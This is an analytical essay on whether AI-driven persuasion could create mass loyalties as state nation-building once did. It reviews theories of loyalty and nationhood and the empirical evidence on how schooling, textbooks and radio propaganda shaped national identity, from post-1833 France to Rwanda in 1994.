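# Could AI persuasion manufacture mass loyalties as nation-building did?

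## What loyalty, nation-building and persuasion mean

Nation-building is the set of policies by which a state tries to give its people a shared sense of belonging to one nation. From the nineteenth century on, governments pursued it through schools, broadcasts, public ceremonies and military service. Many wanted this sense of belonging to be strong enough that people would pay taxes, obey the law and, in a war, fight beside strangers. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now converse with millions of people at once, which raises the question of whether someone could use them to create equally strong attachments, including to things other than nations, such as humanity as a whole, a party or a company.

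Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. Either may result only in a changed opinion. Loyalty is a lasting attachment to a group, cause or person that people keep even when it requires them to give something up. Evidence about opinions does not necessarily apply to loyalty.

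### Loyalty, opinion, obedience and habit

In *The Philosophy of Loyalty*, the American philosopher Josiah Royce (1908) based an entire ethics on loyalty, which he defined as the "willing and practical and thoroughgoing devotion of a person to a cause". Affection may accompany loyalty but is never enough, because a loyal person must also willingly serve a cause and act for it steadily. The cause may be a bad one. Royce's examples include the patriot who lives and perhaps dies for a country, and the ship's captain who keeps working after a disaster and is the last to leave.

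In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Loyalty*, John Kleinig defines loyalty as a practical disposition to stay with an association that one values for its own sake, even when staying may require sacrifice. He judges loyalty by conduct rather than strength of feeling. Royce thinks people are loyal to causes, while Kleinig thinks they are loyal mainly to people and groups, and would call steadfastness towards a principle integrity. This difference is smaller than it looks, since Royce's causes always bind people together. Kleinig also allows that, in theory, someone could be loyal to the whole human race.

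A voter who supports a tariff on imported steel may change her mind after half an hour's talk with a friend. She gives up nothing by doing so, and she would betray nobody if a better argument changed her mind again next week. By contrast, a man who leaves a good job to volunteer for the army after a foreign power attacks his country accepts danger for the sake of a group he calls his own. Kleinig uses this case as an example of loyalty. Experiments on AI persuasion mostly record changes like the voter's.

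The contrast between the voter and the volunteer is not always that clear. If the voter belongs to a steelworkers' union whose members treat support for the tariff as a sign of belonging, she may lose friends by dropping it, and the half-hour conversation has then changed something deeper than an opinion. The volunteer may want the pay or fear his neighbours' contempt. Enlisting is good evidence of loyalty, but staying after the pay stops or the war goes badly is stronger evidence. Royce also objected to treating the warrior as the model of loyalty. War makes the sacrifice easy to see, but a nurse who stays through an epidemic is no less loyal than a soldier.

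Obedience differs from loyalty because it can rest on threats alone. A conscript who reports for duty only to avoid prison does not meet Royce's condition of willingness. Loyal people also often disobey. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished "exit", leaving a failing organisation, from "voice", staying to complain and repair it, and thought loyalty keeps people from leaving long enough to use their voice. Habit is harder to distinguish from loyalty because the two look the same in quiet times. Someone who has stood for the national anthem at every match since childhood may have a deep attachment to the country or none, and nobody can tell which until standing requires a sacrifice.

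A loyalty can be deliberately manufactured and still be a loyalty. In Royce's wording, the loyal person chooses the cause or at least approves it, so even an attachment that a government instilled in a six-year-old could count as willing. Kleinig observes that loyalties to family, country and religion often arise without any choice.

Philosophers disagree about whether loyalty responds to reasons. Ashley Purdy holds that it is insensitive to judgment, and that loyal people act as soon as they see what helps the object of their loyalty and resist reconsidering. If Purdy is right, a persuader who wins arguments may do little to change existing loyalties. Kleinig calls this insensitivity a corruption of loyalty, since trust normally rests on a judgment that its object deserves it. On that view, evidence of betrayal can end a loyalty, and convincing fake evidence perhaps can too.

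### Nation-building and the origins of nations

The political scientist Harris Mylonas (2021), in *State of Nationalism (SoN)*, defines nation-building more widely than the definition above, as the policies that a state's ruling core group adopts towards other groups to keep social order and promote one national story. Those policies range from assimilation to exclusion, and some have been violent. The economists' definition is closer to common usage. Fouka and Reich (2024), in *Nation Building and AI*, mean policies that aim to form citizens' national identities and so shape the political community. Neither definition covers building roads, courts and police forces in a foreign country, which Mylonas calls state-building but journalists often called nation-building during the American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

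Mylonas writes that when nation-building succeeds, people are "primarily loyal to the nation", and recruiting soldiers and collecting taxes become easier. Such loyalty is a stronger result than a common identity, because a person can feel thoroughly Italian and still dodge the draft.

Most scholars since the Second World War have regarded nations as modern, though they disagree about what created them. The philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner thought industrial society did. He argued in *Do nations have navels?* that culture in farming societies mainly marked a person's rank in a stable order. Modern people change jobs and places, and work with words among strangers, so their most valuable possession is command of a standard written culture. Acquiring it takes years of schooling, which usually only a state can fund or supervise. On his account, people whose culture differs from that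 of the offices and schools around them become nationalists because they face constant humiliation.

In *Imagined Communities* (1983), the political scientist Benedict Anderson tried to explain how people who will never meet can feel that they belong together. His answer begins with the novel and the newspaper. In a typical plot, a man quarrels with his wife while his mistress is across town with another lover. The two men may never learn of each other, but the reader pictures both at the same moment, as members of one society. Readers came to picture their fellow nationals in the same way, as strangers going about their lives at the same time. Anderson also tried to explain why people are willing to die for their nation. He argued that as religious belief declined in eighteenth-century Western Europe, the nation offered another form of continuity between the dead and the unborn. He thought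 this explained why nations have tombs of Unknown Soldiers, while a tomb of the Unknown Liberal would seem absurd.

The historian Eric Hobsbawm gave deliberate design a larger role. In *Nations and Nationalism since 1780* (1990), he stressed "artefact, invention and social engineering" and held that states and nationalist movements make nations rather than the reverse. He also wrote that modern nationalism puts duty to the nation before every other public duty, and in a war before every other duty of any kind.

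Anthony Smith, once Gellner's student, objected that such accounts are incomplete. In *Nations and their pasts*, his opening statement in a 1995 debate with Gellner at the University of Warwick, Smith accepted that most nations are recent but argued that many, including France, England and Sweden, grew around older ethnic ties, myths and memories. He thought it hard to explain why ordinary people respond to intellectuals' appeals without these. Gellner answered with the example of the Estonians, who at the start of the nineteenth century had no name for themselves except as people who lived on the land, and who have since built a flourishing national culture. On his view, some nations have an ethnic past, but none needs one.

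The Estonian case shows that a nation can form without an old national self-awareness, but such self-awareness may still matter where people have it. Estonian speakers also already shared a language to build on. Smith's half of the account is the discouraging one for anyone hoping to manufacture loyalties, because it implies that some populations will adopt them and others will not.

Nations can be modern without having been planned. Mylonas groups Gellner and Anderson with scholars who treat nations as by-products of broad changes such as industrialisation and the growth of cities. A government that ran schools during those changes may have received credit for the effects of factories and newspapers.

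Economists have tried to put the individual's side of this into a formula. Abramenko, Korovkin and colleagues (2026), in *War and Nation-Building*, a study of Ukraine, use a model in which the benefit that person *i* gets from identifying with group *j* is

I = (1 − β)S − βd

Here S is the group's status, d is how far the person feels from a typical member, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much fitting in matters compared with status. The distance d is a sum of differences in language, ancestry, customs and so on, each multiplied by the attention the person pays to it. A nation-builder can therefore try to raise the nation's prestige, make people actually more alike, or change which differences they notice. The last is probably the easiest to do by talk, because the other two take something like winning a war or teaching a whole country one language.

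### How researchers measure loyalty

In *The Economics of Nation-Building*, Rohner and Zhuravskaya (2024) sort the available measures into surveys, experimental games and tests run in the field, and actions that signal identity.

Surveys ask people, for example, whether they feel they belong more to the nation or to their ethnic group. Such questions are cheap to ask and easy to compare across countries, but answering them requires no sacrifice, and in wartime people may say what they think the interviewer wants to hear. Their answers can also differ from their conduct. After fighting began in Ukraine in 2014, Abramenko and colleagues report, the share of people calling themselves ethnically Ukrainian rose by about 9 percentage points, while the language they used changed only modestly. After the full-scale invasion of 2022, that share rose by another 6 points, and the share who answered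 the survey in Ukrainian rose by roughly 20. To rule out the possibility that people were just being polite to interviewers, the researchers looked at things people do in private or that require some sacrifice. They followed the same Twitter users over time and examined Google searches, the names parents gave babies, and the weekly Spotify charts, where Ukrainian-language songs went from about 5 percent to nearly 30 percent.

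Old registers record children's names, so historians can use them to measure identity in places where nobody ran a survey, but it is hard to know what a name means. In *On the origins of national identity*, Kersting and Wolf studied German towns after Napoleon and separated "national" first names from those that honoured a ruler. They then checked the measure against behaviour and found that soldiers with national names were more likely to receive honours for bravery in the Franco-German War. This is rare evidence linking a mark of identity to a willingness to make sacrifices, although the soldiers' parents chose the names.

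Votes for separatist or nationalist parties are secret, which encourages honesty, but a voter may care more about pensions than about the nation. Volunteering comes closest to loyalty itself, though the sacrifice it involves varies enormously. Fouka and Reich describe one study that counted Second World War volunteers among the children of German immigrants to the United States, and another that recorded whether Mexican pupils joined a club to clean streets and parks.

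Cooperation games measure trust by having people risk small sums of money under controlled conditions. In the usual trust game, one player receives money and decides how much to pass to a second, the experimenter multiplies that sum, and the second player decides how much to return. Anyone who passes more to members of their own ethnic group reveals a preference they might deny in an interview. Arthur Blouin and Sharun Mukand used such a game in Rwanda, and also let people choose partners for a joint task. However, the stakes are small, and treating a stranger fairly is quite different from making sacrifices for a country.

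### Separating cause from coincidence

We can measure loyalty well and still not know what produced it. Mylonas reports that Amanda Robinson studied sixteen African countries and found that people who had more education, lived in cities and held formal jobs were more likely to put nation before ethnic group. Schooling may have made them so, or ambitious families who already felt at home in the nation may have moved to cities and kept their children in school. Robinson also found stronger national identification in richer countries, but Dominika Koter did not find this pattern in the next four rounds of the same survey.

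Researchers would ideally assign nation-building policies at random, but governments seldom do this, so they look for natural experiments, in which an accident of law, geography or timing exposed some people to a policy and spared similar others. After independence, for example, Tanzania's government moved much of the population into planned, ethnically mixed villages and gave the children political education. In *State Building in a Diverse Society*, Carlitz, Morjaria and Mueller compared people by where they lived and how old they were at the time. Suppose that in heavily affected districts 60 percent of those young enough for the new schooling put the nation first, against 50 percent of their elders, and that in lightly affected districts the figures are 53 and 50. The gap between young and old is 10 points in the heavily affected districts and 3 in the others, so the policy's estimated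 effect is the difference, 7 points. This subtraction removes the effect of anything that made all young Tanzanians more national, and of any lasting differences between the districts. The method fails if the districts were already changing in different ways for some other reason, so careful researchers check the trends from before the policy.

Kersting and Wolf made a narrower comparison, between the names that the same parents gave to children born before and after borders in the German lands shifted unexpectedly around 1815.

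An 1833 French law created a natural experiment by requiring schools in municipalities with more than 500 inhabitants. A village of 510 people and a village of 490 should be much alike in wealth, dialect and piety, yet the law bound only the larger one. If national feeling later jumps at 500 rather than rising gradually with population, the law is the likely cause. Guillaume Blanc and Masahiro Kubo built their study of French schooling on this comparison, which statisticians call a regression discontinuity. It works only if no other rule starts at the same number and officials did not manipulate the count to land on the side they preferred. Even so, the result describes villages near the line and may not hold for Paris. As Fouka and Reich point out, it also measures the combined effect of the language, the lessons, and years of sitting through the same school day as everyone else. Not knowing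 which of these produced the effect is a serious gap for anyone asking whether AI could do the same.

### The argument in four premises

The case that AI could manufacture mass loyalties rests on four claims.

1. States made mass loyalties on purpose.
2. They used means that AI can reproduce or replace.
3. Whoever controls the AI can choose the object of loyalty.
4. Existing safeguards would not stop it.

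It is easy to find evidence that nation-builders intended to create loyalty. After unification in 1860 the Italian statesman Massimo d'Azeglio said that "Italy has been made; now it remains to make Italians", and the man who wrote Italy's 1877 school law wanted a population devoted to fatherland and king. But Mylonas warns against confusing the reasons for starting nation-building with its results, and Koter found that national identity in Ghana owed more to shared political experience than to any state programme. The first premise therefore also needs evidence that the policies worked and that the loyalty would not have developed without them.

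On the second premise, Fouka and Reich suggest that AI could cheaply write a national story into every school subject, tailor it to each pupil and reduce reliance on teachers who might refuse to teach it. But they add that schools built nations partly by giving everyone the same experience, which tailored lessons would not do.

The third premise assumes that people are more pliable than Smith thought. It must also account for backlash, in which a policy strengthens the identity it was meant to weaken. The fourth premise concerns law, company rules and technical controls, but parents, teachers and rival voices are also safeguards, and have existed for longer.

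The conclusion needs all four premises. If each were 80 percent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four hold would be only about 41 percent. The premises are surely not independent, so this figure only illustrates that a conclusion can be doubtful even when each step seems plausible. Some weaker conclusions need fewer premises. If the third fails and the others hold, a government or party could not direct people's loyalty wherever it liked, but it might still use AI to harden loyalties people already have.

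## How schools and a common language built national identity

Scholars often call education the most powerful tool of nation-building. Fouka and Reich quote Napoleon's view that unless children learn from infancy whether to be republicans or monarchists, Catholics or free-thinkers, "the state will not constitute a nation". Nineteenth-century governments spent heavily on schools because they shared this belief, and economists have since used quirks in their school laws to test whether it was right.

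### What a school can change

Schools can change pupils' sense of belonging in at least four ways. They can teach a national story through history, geography and civics. They can teach a common language, which lets people from distant regions understand one another and may lead them to see themselves as one group. They give pupils the same books and routines for years, which may produce a shared outlook whatever the lessons contain. They can also bring together children from groups that would otherwise seldom meet. Most studies can measure only the combined effect, as with the French law of 1833.

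One experiment in Mexico comes close to isolating the effect of the national story. Ben Krause, Michael Kremer and colleagues studied a government programme that took pupils from disadvantaged secondary schools in the city of Puebla on a five-hour tour of museums and monuments. The guides followed a script, based on school textbooks, that presented Mexico as a mixture of cultures and praised indigenous people for helping to build and defend it. According to Fouka and Reich, pupils who took the tour became more likely to identify with Mexican culture, to volunteer for a club that cleaned streets and parks, and to call themselves indigenous. The tour taught them no new language and hardly changed whom they met, so the story probably caused these changes. It may have worked partly because it honoured the identity these pupils already had. Volunteering is a real but small sacrifice, and the results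 of a single afternoon don't show that the pupils' attachment would lead them to make larger ones.

There is less evidence on the effects of contact between groups. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued that contact improves relations when people meet as equals and work towards common goals, and classrooms often satisfy both conditions. In Tanzania's planned villages, national identity and marriage across ethnic lines increased, but children there also received political education. Fouka and Reich know of no study that separates the effect of classroom contact from the effects of the rest of a school reform.

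### Why states built mass schooling

Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Bryony Reich argued in *Nation-Building and Education* (2021) that rulers start to educate the masses when they fear losing power to them. A secure dictator can ignore what ordinary people want, but one who expects democracy knows that a majority will soon choose policy, and so gains by teaching that majority to share the ruler's preferences while the ruler still controls the schools. In their model, the threat of democracy gives rulers the strongest incentive to make a population more alike. France, which had revolutions in 1789, 1830 and 1848, fits this account well.

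The United States is harder to explain, because most American children attended school voluntarily before any state required it. In *Nation-Building Through Compulsory Schooling During the Age of Mass Migration*, Bandiera, Mohnen and colleagues (2017) asked why states passed compulsory schooling laws anyway. Tens of millions of migrants arrived between 1850 and 1914, and some came from European countries that had given them much less exposure to civic values than others had. The version published in 2019 shows that states with more migrants from these countries adopted the laws significantly earlier. It also finds, by comparing counties, that these migrants had less demand for American schooling before the laws.

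They conclude that legislators wanted to instil civic values in newcomers. The second finding leaves some room for another explanation, since a legislator who only wanted every child to read would also have compelled the groups whose children stayed away to attend school. In either case, the evidence concerns why states passed the laws and doesn't show whether the laws made a Sicilian family's children loyal Americans.

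In *Raised to Obey* (2024), the political scientist Agustina Paglayan offers a rival account, that governments built mass schooling mainly to produce obedient subjects. Her earlier research found that governments in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling after civil wars, as Chile's did after its civil war of 1859, particularly in provinces that had rebelled. In her view, frightened elites blamed the violence on the masses' poor morals, which they expected schools to correct.

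Paglayan's account and Alesina's both predict that schools will follow unrest, so the timing of school laws does not show which is right. What the schools taught is more informative, but in France it supports both accounts. François Guizot, the minister responsible for the French law of 1833, wrote that teaching French would spread "the spirit and unity of nationality everywhere". Yet the law listed moral and religious instruction first among the subjects, and the historians François Furet and Jacques Ozouf thought local elites saw the school mostly as a means of control.

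If schools trained people to obey, then those who later paid taxes and reported for military service may have done so out of obedience rather than loyalty. A good test of loyalty requires a case where being loyal to the nation meant disobeying the authorities.

### France after 1833

France had more than forty languages and dialects. In 1794 the revolutionary priest Henri Grégoire estimated that only 3 million of its 29 million people could speak French. The revolutionary governments planned to use public schools to replace the dialects with French, but none of those governments lasted long enough to do it.

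The Guizot law required communes with more than 500 inhabitants to have a primary school for boys. According to Blanc and Kubo (2023), in *French*, the state also chose the textbooks and gave them free to poor pupils. Within three years it had sent out millions, including a million copies of a French reading primer. The number of teacher-training colleges in France rose from three in 1828 to seventy-two in 1834. Inspectors visited classes to check the teaching and make sure no unauthorised books were in use. Attendance was voluntary, but teachers often punished pupils for speaking their home language by beating them or making them carry a token of shame.

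To find out how the law affected speech, Blanc and Kubo used a survey conducted between 1897 and 1901, in which Edmond Edmont, assistant to the linguist Jules Gilliéron, travelled around France asking people in hundreds of places how they pronounced 1,920 words and expressions. Blanc and Kubo took fifty basic words, such as "water", "dog" and "night", and measured how far each place's version was from the one used in Le Plessis-Robinson, a town just outside Paris. They counted the phonetic symbols one must insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, and divided by the length of the longer version. In ordinary spelling, for example, turning the southern *cel* ("sky") into *ciel* takes one insertion, which gives a distance of 1/4, or 0.25. Turning *ceu* into *ciel* takes an insertion and a replacement, which gives 0.5.

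Villages just below 500 inhabitants had an average distance of about 0.5 from French. Those just above 500 were about 0.1 closer, a reduction of roughly 20 percent. Vocabulary accounted for about three quarters of the effect and pronunciation for the rest. The sample is small, with 60 to 141 villages near the threshold depending on the calculation, and the margin of error puts the reduction between about 10 and 35 percent. But the result passes several checks. Villages on either side of the threshold were similar in altitude, distance from Paris and distance from railways. When Blanc and Kubo repeated the analysis as if the law had applied at a different population, the effect disappeared.

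The new school buildings may have mattered less than the teaching in them. About two thirds of municipalities of this size already offered some teaching before the law. Among small municipalities that did, 43 percent taught reading and writing, 3 percent geography and only 1 percent history. Blanc and Kubo therefore suspect that the standard curriculum and the newly trained teachers accounted for most of the schools' effect, though they lack the data to separate them.

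In *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976), the historian Eugen Weber placed the transformation of rural France later, between 1870 and the First World War, when railways, roads, military service and free compulsory schooling reached the countryside. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Most adults in 1900 were too old to have benefited from the free and compulsory schools of the 1880s, so those schools cannot explain the difference at 500 inhabitants. However, even villages on the favoured side of that line were still about 0.4 away from French in 1900, and most rural people did not speak it. Nearly seventy years after the Guizot law passed, it had closed only about a fifth of the gap. The comparison also cannot detect anything that changed both kinds of village equally, as a railway might. The law seems to have started a change that later governments, and probably the railways, completed.

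### From speaking French to fighting for France

A Breton farmer might learn French to sell cattle, without feeling any loyalty to France. The Second World War provides a much better test of loyalty, because after 1940 the French government at Vichy collaborated with Germany and demanded obedience. Anyone who joined the Resistance disobeyed that government and risked death.

Blanc and Kubo traced 42,441 Resistance medals to the recipients' birthplaces. Close to 30 percent of municipalities near the threshold had produced at least one recipient, and those above it were significantly more likely to have done so. They were also less likely to have produced someone who joined the Gestapo, German intelligence or the Waffen-SS, although only about 2 percent of municipalities near the threshold had any such collaborator. Of the schooling research discussed here, this study comes closest to measuring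 loyalty, and obedience alone cannot easily explain its findings.

The medal finding is still weaker than the language result. It is reliable for whether a place produced any recipients, but less so for how many. A larger set of 375,346 reported Resistance members, most of whom never received medals, gives a less precise result. The timing is also puzzling, because people aged 18 to 60 in 1942 were born after 1881, so most of them grew up with the free compulsory schools that all villages had by then. If the Guizot law made them braver, it must have done so through their parents, grandparents and neighbours. That would be impressive evidence of a lasting effect, but over more than a century the villages could also have come to differ in other ways. For instance, better schooling might have sent more people to cities where Resistance networks were easier to join.

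Blanc and Kubo also counted soldiers who died for France in the two world wars and found no difference at the threshold. They had expected none, because a conscript's death depends largely on where the army sends him.

Blanc and Kubo's third piece of evidence is political opinion. In 1969 President Charles de Gaulle asked voters to approve a reform that would give the regions more power, and 52.4 percent voted no. Using results from Lorraine and Provence, they found that support for the reform was 2 to 6 percentage points lower in municipalities above the line. They claim that without nation-building the reform would have passed and southern France would now resemble Catalonia. That is a lot to conclude from two regions, especially since de Gaulle had promised to resign if he lost, which meant many people were voting on whether he should stay.

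The same municipalities gave fewer votes to the nationalist Marine Le Pen in 2017 and slightly more support to the European treaties in the 1992 and 2005 referendums. The authors regard these findings as suggestive. If they hold up, schools that strengthened attachment to France did not make people more hostile to Europe and may have made them a little friendlier.

*The Making of France* (Blanc and Kubo, 2026) now presents the spread of French as its central result. It still describes the construction of a national identity, but its abstract no longer mentions the Resistance, the collaborators or the referendum. The claim that schools spread a language deserves more confidence than the claim that they led people to join the Resistance.

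### Why the French schools succeeded

The law worked better in some places than in others. Blanc and Kubo used subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, the major reference work of the French Enlightenment, to find where educated elites (called "knowledge elites" in the 2026 version) had lived in the late 1770s. Schooling changed local speech more where there were many subscribers nearby. The effect was not larger in richer areas in general, so wealth alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

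Such people mattered because Paris could not run thousands of village schools alone. Local councils arranged funding and supervised teachers, and district councils chose textbooks from the approved list. But Guizot complained in 1834 that 21,000 municipalities either felt no need for primary education or did not dare to do what it required. The Church could also help or hinder. The effect was larger where most priests had sworn allegiance to the secular state during the Revolution. In the Breton district of Morbihan, where most had refused, priests opposed teaching children French for fear of exposing them to dangerous books and irreligious company.

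The effect also depended on parents' demand for education. No law forced children to attend, so the schools could change only those who came. The effect was larger in areas where pupil numbers rose fastest, and in areas with more steam power, where education probably paid better. These comparisons are less certain than the main result because they divide an already small sample. Fouka and Reich add that a boy who learned French could hope for a job in the growing state administration. This evidence suggests that French families accepted the national language partly because it was useful to them. AI tutors would not create that condition just by teaching well.

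A similar policy in Sweden shows that free schools in the national language can have the opposite effect. From 1889 the Swedish state funded schools in Tornedalen, a mostly Finnish-speaking region on the border with Finland, on condition that they taught only in Swedish. Sandström (2026), in *Education, Language, and Identity*, compared age groups in villages with and without such a school. Those young enough to attend later gave their own children names that were less Swedish. On a 100-point scale, the average fell by 1.3 points from about 20, or roughly 6 percent. The effect came mainly from men, who were also the ones whose schooling increased. Their communities were meanwhile choosing names that were more Swedish, so these men seem to have reacted to the schools as individuals rather than followed their neighbours.

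### Catalonia after 1983

France changed the language, the curriculum, the teachers and the number of schools together. In Catalonia, researchers can study the effect of changing the language of teaching when most children already go to school. Under the dictator Francisco Franco, Spanish had been the only language of education. In 1983 the regional parliament voted without opposition to make pupils fluent in both Catalan and Spanish, and Catalan gradually became the main language of instruction. People born before 1970 had finished compulsory schooling by 1983, while those born later had between one and ten years of it under the new system.

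Clots-Figueras and Masella (2013), in *Education, language and identity*, used a 2001 survey to compare people with different amounts of schooling in Catalan. The survey asked respondents to describe their identity on a five-point scale from only Spanish to only Catalan. Those with longer exposure to Catalan schooling felt more Catalan, even if their parents were not of Catalan origin, and the exposure also affected their political preferences. Other scholars have cited this finding as evidence that the schools helped cause the later independence movement.

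*Bilingual Education and Identity* (Caminal, Di Paolo and Ferrer-i-Carbonell, 2025), a much larger reassessment, reached a different conclusion using 18,081 responses collected between 2014 and 2020. Each year of exposure to the reform lowered the chance that a person felt "only Catalan" by half a percentage point. Ten years would lower it by 5 points, from 38 percent among people not exposed to the reform. Exposure had almost no effect on support for independence or on whether people considered Catalan their own language.

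The two studies reach different results mainly because they model age differently and use different data. In a survey taken in a single year, everyone born in 1975 is the same age, so researchers cannot directly separate the effect of new schooling from the effect of being young. Clots-Figueras and Masella dealt with this by assuming that identity changes with age along a curve that could bend several times. When Caminal and colleagues repeated the analysis with a simpler curve, the effect of schooling disappeared. Their data cover seven years and include people born in the same year but surveyed at different ages.

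The other reason is that one of the 2013 study's measures of Catalan identity grouped people who felt equally Spanish and Catalan with those who felt more Catalan. That put 87 percent of the sample in a single category. Someone who moved from feeling mostly Spanish to feeling equally both would count as having become more Catalan, though they might just as well have become less partisan.

The newer study is more convincing on both points. It also shows that the effect differed by native language. Ten years of exposure reduced the share of native Spanish speakers who felt only Catalan by about 9 percentage points, from 15 percent, but schooling had no effect on that feeling among native Catalan speakers. Caminal and colleagues suspect that Spanish-speaking families reacted by working harder to keep a Spanish identity, much as German-American families resisted when some states banned German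 from their schools. However, their data cover a tense period, when calling oneself "only Catalan" had become close to a political declaration. The same answer may have meant something different in 2001.

Both studies rely on survey answers, so neither measures loyalty, but they make it doubtful that people who learn a language automatically take on the identity associated with it. Native Spanish speakers learned Catalan, and it became more useful to them, but this did not make them feel more Catalan. Politics seems to have had much more influence than lessons. Support for independence had long been around 15 to 20 percent. In 2010, Spain's Constitutional Court cut back the region's powers, mass protests followed, and support rose to almost 50 percent within several years.

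Families are still fighting over the policy in court. According to a column in the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026), the European Court of Human Rights rejected families' appeal in June 2026 over a ruling that a school in Canet must teach one class a quarter of its lessons in Spanish.

### Rewriting the textbooks

Some governments have changed what schools teach without changing the language of instruction. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new senior high school textbooks with the stated aim of shaping students' values. They taught that the government was subject to law, described the country's "socialist democracy" and emphasized the limits of free markets. Provinces adopted the books in different years, so students who entered Peking University at the same time could have read different accounts of their government.

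For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Davide Cantoni, Yuyu Chen and colleagues surveyed Peking University students and compared those who had studied the old and new textbooks. Fouka and Reich report that students who had used the new textbooks trusted officials more, considered China more democratic, and were more sceptical of both unconstrained democracy and unconstrained markets. A government can therefore change the opinions of even very able students with a few new chapters. But Cantoni's team called its evidence on behaviour mixed, and no one in the survey had to give up anything for China. Peking University students may also be unusually receptive to textbooks, since they had to master them to get in.

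In a smaller experiment in Finland, from 1973 to 1975, one municipality gave its fifth-graders a new history and social studies course based on Marxist-Leninist ideas. The handouts described world history as a class struggle and the Soviet Union as a country of equals without unemployment. In *Long-Run Consequences of Propaganda in the Classroom* (2024), Jaakko Meriläinen and Matti Mitrunen compared these pupils with others who had not taken the course. According to Fouka and Reich, those who had taken it earned substantially less as adults. They worked fewer hours, went more often into occupations such as teaching and nursing, and were less likely to reach upper management.

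If the course persuaded some of its students to give up income for work they thought worthwhile, it produced something deeper than an opinion. But working fewer hours is not obviously a sacrifice, and low earnings can also result from a poor education or a damaged reputation. The experiment covered only one municipality, so a local economic problem affecting the same children could have had similar effects. Even if the course did change what these people valued in a career, their incomes are not evidence that it made them loyal to the Soviet Union or to a party.

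Nazi Germany tried to use schools to create hatred of Jews. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to compare Germans of different ages. They classed people as committed anti-Semites if they gave extreme answers to a series of questions about Jews. The share of committed anti-Semites was two to three times higher among those who had grown up under the regime than in the population as a whole. Germans who were already adults when Hitler took power were less anti-Semitic, so old age does not explain the pattern.

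The surveys took place more than fifty years after the Nazi regime's defeat and included people who had lived nearly all their adult lives in a country that condemned its ideas. Few studies of persuasion find effects that last this long. Schools were not solely responsible, because the same children were also members of the Hitler Youth and were surrounded by Nazi radio, newspapers and films. The surveys measured hostility towards Jews rather than loyalty to Germany or to Hitler, although a regime may use a common enemy to strengthen both kinds of loyalty.

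The indoctrination worked best on people born in districts where anti-Semitic parties had been popular before 1914. Their parents and neighbours were more likely to repeat what the teacher said. In Tornedalen and among Catalonia's Spanish speakers, by contrast, children brought home lessons that many of their families had reason to resist.

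## What broadcasts and leaders did to national feeling

A radio station can reach millions of adults in one evening, while a school needs years to change a child. In August 1933 Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, said that the Nazis could not have taken power, or used it as they had, without the radio. Goebbels had reason to exaggerate, and some historians think he did. Economists have since tested such claims by working out where people could receive a signal.

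### How hills and transmitters show what radio did

To measure a broadcast's effect, researchers compare places that its signal reached with similar places that it missed. Comparing listeners with non-listeners would prove little, because convinced nationalists are more likely to tune in to a nationalist station. Researchers predict the signal's strength at each place with the Irregular Terrain Model, an engineering formula that uses the transmitter's position and power and the shape of the land. In open space, doubling the distance from the transmitter cuts the signal's power to a quarter, and a hill in between can block most of the signal.

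Broadcasters put transmitters where they want an audience, so who lives near one isn't random. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) addressed this in Rwanda by comparing villages within the same commune, a small administrative area, and adjusting for their altitude and their distance from the transmitters. The remaining differences in reception depended largely on whether a hilltop happened to block the signal.

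Much of Germany is too flat for this method, so *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) relied partly on distance from transmitters, adjusting for population, earlier votes and nearness to cities. Distance is less convincing than terrain, but the abrupt changes in the radio's political content in 1929 and 1933 help make up for this. If places with good reception moved away from the Nazis after the first change and towards them after the second, a lasting difference between those places and others can hardly explain both shifts.

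### Votes and killings

German radio avoided politics until 1929, and radio reception had no effect on how people voted in 1928. When the Nazis and other right-wing parties then organised a referendum against war reparations, the government responded with political broadcasts and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis took over the stations, and he spoke on the radio 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

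Adena and colleagues estimate that in September 1930 each additional percentage point of households with a radio subscription lowered the Nazi vote by 0.217 points. The average subscription rate across districts, as predicted from signal strength, was 18.76 percent. This implies that radio lowered the party's vote by about 4.1 points (0.217 × 18.76), from 22.3 percent to the 18.2 percent it received. The same calculation for March 1933 suggests that radio raised the party's vote by 2.9 points, from 41.0 to 43.9 percent. Both calculations compare the actual result with a Germany without any radio, which goes well beyond the data, since even the district with the fewest subscriptions in 1931 had more than four per hundred households. The exact sizes are therefore less reliable than the finding that radio reduced the Nazi vote in 1930 and increased it in 1933.

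The democratic government's broadcasts seem to have worked better than Goebbels's. Economists compare such campaigns by their persuasion rate, the share of an audience that changes its behaviour because of what it heard. If four voters listened to each subscribed radio set, the rate was about 37 percent for the democratic government's broadcasts in 1930 and 10 percent for the Nazi broadcasts in 1933. The Nazi campaign was shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. It is also easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into it, because people who stay at home count as successes.

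In 1932 radio reception made no difference to how many people joined the Nazi party, but between February and May 1933 more people joined where reception was good. Joining a party usually requires more commitment than voting for it, but the Nazis had just won power and could offer members jobs and protection. So many people applied that the party stopped admitting members in May. Few of these recruits had needed to give anything up for the party by then.

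The most notorious use of radio propaganda was in the Rwandan genocide of 1994, when extremists from the Hutu majority organised the killing of at least half a million members of the Tutsi minority. The political scientist Scott Straus writes in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* that it has become a "textbook case" of hate speech leading to violence. The station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) described Tutsi as cockroaches, called for their extermination and made clear that the government would not punish the killers.

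Yanagizawa-Drott measured participation by counting prosecutions in village courts, about 77,000 for organised militia violence and 433,000 for violence by individuals. Villages with full RTLM reception had 62 to 69 percent more prosecutions than villages with none. The station accounted for an estimated 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10 percent of the total. It accounted for 29 percent of militia violence but only 6.5 percent of individual violence. About 16,000 of the roughly 22,000 additional militia members joined because people in neighbouring villages could hear the station. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the much less extreme government station, had no detectable effect.

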